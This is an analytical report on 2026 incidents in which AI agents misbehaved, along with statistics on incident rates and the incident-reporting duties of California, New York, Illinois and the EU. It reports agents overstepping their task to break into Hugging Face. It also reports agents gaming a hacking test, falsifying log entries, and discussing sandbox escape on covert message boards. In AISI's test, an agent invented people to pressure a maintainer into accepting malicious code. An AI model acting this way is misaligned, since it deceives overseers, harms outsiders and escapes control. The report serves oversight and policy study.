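The best-known case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the test in which models try to attack real software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some set up a shared message board. On July 11, they used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident ten days later. According to a Reuters story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House adviser was monitoring the situation, and two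 members of Congress proposed letting officials order companies to shut down dangerous models.

By then, OpenAI's agents had already taken over DseWiki, a largely disused German wiki for programmers. They posted links there from May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents using 3,700 different names shared test answers and discussed escaping their restricted environment. Business Today (2026) reported that the wiki's moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages. Researchers including the head of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, told Reuters they found the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

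The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and has found no real-world harm.

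| Incident in 2026 | When the agents acted | When the responsible organisation knew | When and how outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8 to 13 | By July 20 at the latest, when OpenAI copied the message board | Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13; OpenAI told the public on July 21 |
| German wiki | May 24 to July 2 | Some weeks before the public did | The moderator noticed spam on June 2; researchers identified the agents in late August; Reuters reported it in early September |
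| AISI's test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | The maintainer dealt with the false identities during the test; AISI published its account by late August |

The public therefore learned about the wiki more than three months after the agents arrived there. It isn't clear how much of that delay was OpenAI's choice. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22, when their activity suddenly stopped, but it could also have stopped because a test ended. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, citing Reuters, reports only that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

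OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That is a reasonable description of one report's scope, but two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of them as saying that the company refused to answer. OpenAI had given a partial warning in August, when it told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A careful listener could have guessed that there were more cases, but would not have known where they were or whom they had affected.

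### What METR could examine

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The team couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

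OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor guide to how many agents had not taken part. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied transcripts from nearly 1,200 agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts had small parts missing.

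Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. Relying on Sol is the weakest part of the method. Sol made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and its summaries could be too favourable to the agents. Some of the attacking agents had also been running on Sol. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

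On July 28, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation should try to answer after an incident like this. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day covered close versions of six of those questions, added one and left out three.

| Question | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
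| What instructions did the agents have? | To attack a piece of software using one specified flaw and nothing else |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main board on July 8, began attacking Hugging Face on July 11 and had mostly stopped by July 13 |
| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help other agents cheat on the test |
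| Did they hide what they did? | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? (added at OpenAI's request) | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | Outside the agreement |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the agreement |
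| How did the behaviour arise in training, and what would fix it? | Outside the agreement |

The first seven answers explain this incident well, but a forecaster would mostly need the last three to estimate the chance of another. METR mentioned in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The wiki, a large example of this, became public about nine days after METR's report.

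The period METR could study was also restricted. OpenAI reported that agents gained further control over its infrastructure between July 13 and July 19, after that period ended. For forecasting loss of control, that week may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer must rely on its own systems to stop its agents.

### Evidence of a wider pattern

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He said that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and that the attack was an "offshoot" of this more ambitious effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), also addresses patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. He told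 the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

The problem seems to extend beyond OpenAI. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own hacking tests on July 30. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat, though most cheating on tests harms nobody.

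Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of this training. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Neither pause was long enough to change a forecast of AI progress much, but they are better evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the problem, because stopping work on its best models is expensive.

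During the second pause, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios's judgement that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. Tens of thousands of episodes could reflect a very common failure or a rare one, depending on how much work the agents had done.

### Why a count needs a denominator

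Suppose two developers each record five incidents, one over a million agent-hours (a thousand agents running for a thousand hours each) and the other over 100 million. The first developer's rate is 5 incidents per million agent-hours, a hundred times the second's rate of 0.05. If these rates hold and each developer runs agents for another 100 million agent-hours, the first should expect 500 incidents and the second five.

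A small count is also a rough guide to the true rate. If incidents happen independently and the true average for a period is *λ*, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is

e^−*λ* × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

A count of five incidents is compatible with a true average of about 1.6 to 11.7. At an average of 1.6, five or more incidents would occur only about 2.5% of the time, as would five or fewer at an average of 11.7. The range is therefore 1.6 to 11.7 incidents per million agent-hours for the first developer and 0.016 to 0.117 for the second. These ranges are wide but far from overlapping, so even rough figures for total use would be enough to distinguish the two developers' incident rates.

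By the same method, one incident is compatible with an average of 0.03 to 5.6, and two with 0.24 to 7.2. A second incident therefore raises the lowest plausible average almost tenfold, but the highest by less than a third. The wiki incident did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it mattered to forecasters because it made that attack harder to dismiss as a freak event.

A record of no incidents can be less reassuring than a record of five. A developer that finds no incidents in 10,000 agent-hours could still have a true rate of about 370 per million agent-hours, far above the first developer's upper limit of 11.7.

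Total use also grows quickly. OpenAI's agents did 84% more work per researcher in October than in mid-August. If the numbers of researchers and incidents had stayed the same, the incident rate per agent workday would have fallen by 46%, but someone watching only the incident count would have seen no improvement.

The choice of denominator can change an incident rate as much as the number of incidents does. Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, but METR reported tens of thousands.

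| Agents included | Share that joined the attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 50,000 | 1.4% |
| All agents launched, if there were 10,000 | 7% |
| The 1,200 or so that used the message board | 58% |
| The 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | Over 90% |

These are useful for different purposes. Someone forecasting how many agents will misbehave in the next large test needs one of the first two. An engineer deciding what to fix would learn more from the last, which suggests that almost nothing stopped agents from misbehaving once they could talk to each other.

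The table also shows a limit of the formula. The 700 attackers recruited one another, so they did not act independently. Counting them as 700 incidents would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is, but counting them as one would hide how many agents took part. A record should give both the number of incidents and the number of agents involved.

AISI published enough to calculate rates for each model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If both models were equally likely to take such action, Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. But one agent left instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent, and the difference between the models is less certain than the 2% suggests.

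The risk per hour also depends on the task. The second developer in the example might run the same million hours of hacking tests as the first, with the same five incidents, and add 99 million hours of routine coding. Its overall incident rate would be a hundred times lower even though its hacking tests were just as dangerous. Developers should therefore break down their totals by type of task and by what the agents could reach.

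### What a record should contain

Without a standard record, public databases can give the wrong dates for incidents. The incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least three entries about the German wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who counted entries by year would find one incident in each of three years, although both incidents happened in 2026. Journalists make similar mistakes, as when Fortune (2026) dated the July attack to August.

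A usable record would have at least nine fields. AISI has published something on all of them, but outsiders investigating the wiki could fill in only some.

| Field | AISI's test | German wiki, as seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of start, discovery and end | July 25; July 28; July 28 | May 24; OpenAI's discovery date not visible; July 2 |
| Model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without hacking filters | Agents that researchers attribute to OpenAI |
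| Task | Breaking into a simulated network; faulty instructions made some runs look impossible | Apparently a timed test |
| Autonomy | Many steps without human help, with open internet access | Agents posted despite OpenAI's restrictions |
| Detection | General security monitoring, after the fact | A moderator, then volunteer researchers |
| Severity | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code; no known harm | Tens of hours of a moderator's time |
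| Near misses | A maintainer refused the malicious code | Agents discussed impersonating moderators |
| Total use | 122 runs, with separate totals for the two models | 3,700 names, but no count of agents that never posted |
| Share of use monitored | Staff reviewed every run afterwards, but AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test | Not visible |

Developers need more than one scale to record how severe an incident was. METR (2026) grades incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and by deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). A developer could add scales for actual harm and for potential harm, meaning harm that nearly occurred. AISI's incident would score high on overreach, deceptiveness and potential harm but zero so far on actual harm, and a single grade could not show that difference.

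To describe an agent's autonomy, developers could list what it had permission to do. An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that regulators can observe this authority more easily than general ability, since a system either can or can't reach a protected database. After an incident, the list would also show whether the agent exceeded its permissions or someone had given it too many. AISI's agents, for instance, misused internet access that AISI had given them rather than breaking out of their test environment.

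Near misses are valuable mainly because they are more common than incidents. If a developer's yearly incidents rise from five to ten while total use stays the same, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 15% of the time. If its near misses rise from 50 to 100, that probability is less than one in 10,000. Analysts could therefore detect a worsening trend much sooner from near misses, as long as the developer keeps looking for them in the same way.

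A company could not write a full record for each of tens of thousands of episodes, but it could write one for each serious episode and report totals for the rest. AI could help sort them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that with refined prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 classified a pilot sample of incidents at least as consistently as people did. METR's trouble with Sol suggests that people should still check a random sample. If they checked 400 of 20,000 episodes graded as minor and found eight serious ones, the developer would have missed about 400 serious episodes in all, and plausibly from 170 to 780.

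### Whether reporting discourages companies from looking

The concern that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for problems also applies to outside investigations. During its investigation at OpenAI, METR worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

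Openness carried legal risks for OpenAI. On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company over the Hugging Face incident. Liu reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A lawyer advising another developer might reasonably conclude that investigating incidents too closely is risky.

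But staying quiet about the wiki didn't protect OpenAI either. Within hours of the first report, volunteers were finding more sites that the agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A company has good reason to disclose an incident first if outsiders are likely to find it anyway. It has much less reason when everything happened inside the company, where volunteers searching the web can't find it. Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that many incidents may never become public.

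The MIT initiative credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, and these industries have made reporting less risky for those who report in several ways. American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. American hospitals can send safety analyses to specialist organisations under a 2005 law that keeps the analyses out of most lawsuits, but courts can still obtain the original medical records. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to share lessons privately, and they also report significant events to their regulator.

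The hospital rule would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could keep its analysis of a near miss out of court, but anyone its agents harmed could still obtain the logs. This would be compatible with strict liability, which the law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers to consider at the Senate hearing. Under his proposal, companies would be liable without proof of fault when their agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

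Anonymity would work less well for AI developers than it does for pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident may reveal whose it was. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because the people who report are not a random sample, as NASA warns users of its own data. Forecasters need rules that require developers to report serious incidents, total use and the share of use monitored. A confidential channel could then collect the details of near misses. Laws already require some incident reports, though definitions and deadlines vary. But a list of serious incidents without total use and the share monitored would favor developers that monitor less, because they would find fewer incidents to report.

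Suppose one developer monitors all its agents' work and finds five incidents, while another does the same amount of work, monitors 5% of it and finds one. By count alone, the first looks five times as dangerous, but one incident in 5% of the second developer's work implies about 20 in all of it. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and it assumes that the unmonitored work is similar to the monitored work. Monitoring more would give the second developer a better estimate and might also improve its reputation.

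## What the laws in force require: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires AI developers to report some incidents, but state officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was not one of them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with them.

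### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its size, Anthropic's computing fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about three days. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

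Under SB 53, most of the duties and all of the penalties fall on large developers. So a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident, and face no fine.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, and risks from internal use. Developers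 must follow their frameworks, review them every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must use it to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Internal use does not count as a release. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish a report on Claude Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only its staff could use the model, and OpenAI did not have to publish one on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved.

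California's SB 53 requires large developers to confidentially send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They submit it through the same online portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain, so it need not name a model, give the date when staff began using it, or describe how much of the company's work the model does.

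The filing dates are also flexible. If Anthropic filed on the last day of each calendar quarter, the state would have received its first summary after staff began using Mythos Preview on March 31, a week before the public announcement. If it filed a month after each quarter ended, the summary would have arrived after the announcement.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
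- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

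The definitions leave out some events that an overseer would want to know about immediately. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first definition would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. These rules apply only to documents that companies publish to comply with the law, so they did not cover what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

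SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

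Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. Those protections don't cover engineers with no safety duties, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off the list of people whom employees may safely tell, so even a safety researcher who qualified would get no protection under these provisions for talking to METR, which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to.

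The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

### What the first year showed

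Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Breaking them could violate SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public. But making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because vague commitments are harder to break.

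Compliance with the confidential part of the law is harder to judge. At a hearing on August 10, the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Her uncertainty about compliance is understandable, because Cal OES may send incident reports to the legislature, but SB 53 doesn't list summaries of internal-use risk among the documents the agency may pass on. The first official figures will be anonymous totals of incidents, which Cal OES must report yearly from January 1, 2027.

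*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, views SB 53 more favourably, calling it a critical first step. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. It says California should also strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

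The first two of these make up most of what "verify" requires, so the study is stronger evidence that the law is well designed than that it has worked. Some of the study's contributors also have a stake in the subject. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, helped lead the 2025 state report that first outlined the approach and has since joined Anthropic.

According to the study, California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. By the end of the summer, how to sort incident information looked the most urgent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

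### How the other laws differ

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of incident. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the shared approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

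The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

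New York's most important addition is a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for. The office can make rules, including new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore ask developers when they first used a model internally, or even how they divide their compute, without a new law. California gave Cal OES no comparable power. A company would probably challenge a New York rule that went far beyond catastrophic risk.

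Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report, and they must report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Its law protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the only one of the three state laws to require yearly independent audits. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

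These audits and the duty to publish a framework do not start until January 1, 2028. The auditors check only whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed, with ten safety and security commitments for models that may pose systemic risk. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies may comply with the law in other ways, but those that sign the code agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model.

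In a model report, the company explains how it tested the model, drew out the model's full abilities and scored the results, and how much access outside evaluators had. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must describe how it has used the model, including any use in developing other models. Companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

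The code also asks companies to estimate in their safety frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. An analyst could learn a lot by comparing companies' estimates, but the public receives only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

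The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but that the Commission, acting through its AI Office, could demand information, require access to models or order recalls only from August 2, 2026. The Commission can now also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

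### Which missing information the laws cover

The table below shows what each law requires regarding the kinds of information forecasters lack. The duties listed for New York and Illinois start in 2027 unless the entry gives a later date.

| Kind of information | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | **Required, loosely.** Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk; every three months or on the company's own schedule; goes to Cal OES | **Required, loosely.** Same summary; every three months or as the state agrees; goes to the financial regulator | **Required, loosely.** Same summary; every three months or as the state agrees; goes to the emergency agency | **Partly required.** Description of how the company has used each model it sells; at release, then at least every six months for the best models; goes to the AI Office |
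| Compute allocation | **Not required** | **Not required,** but the regulator may be able to add it | **Not required** | **Not required.** The AI Office can obtain the training compute of each model, but not the company's split |
| Research automation | **Not required** unless the company's own risk assessment covers it | **Not required** unless the assessment covers it or the regulator adds it | **Not required** unless the assessment covers it | **Partly required.** Description of each model's use in developing others, with no set measures; same timing as internal use; goes to the AI Office |
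| Test conditions | **Barely required.** Summary of risk assessments and results; at each release; public | **Barely required.** Same as California | **Barely required.** Same summary, in machine-readable form; public. From 2028, auditors see unredacted documents once a year | **Required in detail.** Methods, elicitation, scoring and samples; at release and in updates; goes to the AI Office, with some summaries public |
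| Incidents | **Required if one of four definitions applies.** Date, reasons and short description; within 15 days; goes to Cal OES, with anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | **Same definitions.** Similar contents; within 72 hours; goes to the financial regulator, with yearly totals from 2028 | **Same definitions.** Similar contents; within 72 hours; goes to the emergency agency and attorney general, with yearly totals from 2029 | **Required if serious.** Dates, harm, chain of events, model and response; first report within 2 to 15 days; goes to the AI Office and national authorities |

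None of the laws requires companies to disclose the figures that would have helped most with the AI Futures Project's forecast, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research or how fast its compute for experiments is growing. This is partly deliberate, because the three states wrote their laws to prevent catastrophes, and a company can automate much of its research without any single incident that harms people.

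The state laws and the EU code differ most in what they require developers to disclose about test conditions. A company could satisfy SB 53 by summarising an assessment that found its model unable to break into a hardened network, without mentioning that the model was given too few tokens per attempt to succeed. A model report under the EU code should disclose the token limit to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

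No law requires a company to report how much work its agents did or what share of it anyone monitored, so officials couldn't use the reports to compare companies' incident rates.

### Would the 2026 incidents have been reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is wrong to give the exclusion as part of the reason no report was required. SB 53 also applies to incidents with unreleased models, which is why the report form includes a question about internal use.

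The definitions are the main obstacle. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the attack against the definition of an incident that all three states share. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's report in late August described falsified log entries, which are some evidence that they had. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before that report.

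It would still be hard to show that the attack demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could argue that hundreds of agents had organised a cyberattack on a real company without human direction, which SB 53 lists as a route to catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents wanted test answers and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, so these are poor conditions for requiring a first report.

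The EU code has a more suitable category, serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. Signatories, including OpenAI, must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. But the EU's rules cover models on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, so a report was probably due, though the Commission couldn't yet have enforced the duty.

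The next table applies the laws to four cases. It assumes that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack on July 20, the latest possible date, and of the wiki activity on June 22, when Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down. The New York and Illinois column shows what would have happened if those states' laws had already applied.

| Case | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
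| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES, but arguable; due August 4 | Equally arguable; due July 23 | Probably; due July 25 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Probably not; due July 7 if so | Probably not; due June 25 if so | Doubtful, because the harm was small; due June 27 if so |
| Agents misbehave in the UK AI Security Institute's test | No | No | Probably not, because the malicious code never got in |
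| Claude models break into three companies' systems during Anthropic's tests | Probably not, unless they deceived Anthropic; due 15 days after discovery | Probably not, unless they deceived Anthropic; due in 72 hours | Possibly, depending on how serious the breaches were; due in five days |

Oddly, the fourth definition in the state laws doesn't cover the British case. The Mythos 5 agent that invented false identities was plainly deceptive, but it deceived a software maintainer and not Anthropic, its developer. The institute hadn't trained the models, so any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI once they heard about the incident.

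A faster deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these reports would have been due. It would have mattered much more for the wiki. A report on July 7 would have reached California before the attack on Hugging Face began and about two months before the public learned about the wiki from Reuters. An official who read that OpenAI's agents were coordinating on outside websites could have asked what the company was doing to stop them.

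Federal law fills few of these gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule didn't apply to OpenAI, which is private. It will apply to Anthropic once its shares are publicly traded, but a near miss that alarms safety researchers may not be material to investors. Every state has a law on leaks of personal data, but these laws mainly concern the people whose data leaked.

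### Confidential reports and the people who read them

Most of the disclosures these laws require go to officials, so forecasters may never see them. Officials can still use them to question a company, alert other agencies or open an investigation without publishing anything. For instance, a regulator with both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report could have asked for clearer public wording about research acceleration without revealing any secrets.

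An official who receives reports from every large developer can also notice patterns that no single company can see. If three companies each reported that their agents had set up hidden message boards, the official could warn the other developers. The companies might be unwilling to share this with one another directly.

The anonymous yearly totals will help forecasters somewhat, but how much depends on how broadly incidents are defined. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that developers have a serious hidden problem with controlling their agents. Under a narrow definition, she might expect a total of zero with 95% probability if there is no such problem and 90% if there is. A zero would then lower her estimate only to 9.5%. Under a broader definition, the probability of a zero if there is a problem might be 30%, and a zero would lower her estimate to about 3%. California's first report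 could easily show no incidents for 2026, which would be little reassurance.

The main objection to relying on confidential reports is that regulators may lack the staff to use them. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of them but gets almost none of the benefit. If eight companies filed every three months, Cal OES would receive 32 summaries of internal-use risk a year. One person could read those in a few weeks, but telling whether they are wrong would be much harder. METR's team took eleven weeks to assess acceleration at Anthropic alone, with far better access than a summary will give any state official.

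Officials also have to compete for experts with the companies they oversee. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined Cal OES, but Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and one of the study's advisers is at OpenAI.

New York's funding rule is a sensible response to this problem. If its office cost $10 million a year and five large developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, which is little for companies of their size. The office could pay specialists closer to what industry does without depending on the state budget. Illinois relies more on private auditors, who can develop expertise by working for several developers. But each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

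State officials also need to be able to pass information to the federal government, which, as Arnold and Llerena point out, usually has the most expertise and authority when a model threatens national security. California and Illinois allow officials to send incident reports to federal agencies, but neither explicitly allows them to send the summaries of internal-use risk. New York explicitly allows its office to share both with other government bodies. If a summary showed that a company's unreleased model could break into hardened networks, a New York official could send it to a federal agency the same day, while a California official would first have to ask a lawyer whether the law allowed it.

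## Proposed rules for reporting how AI is used to build AI

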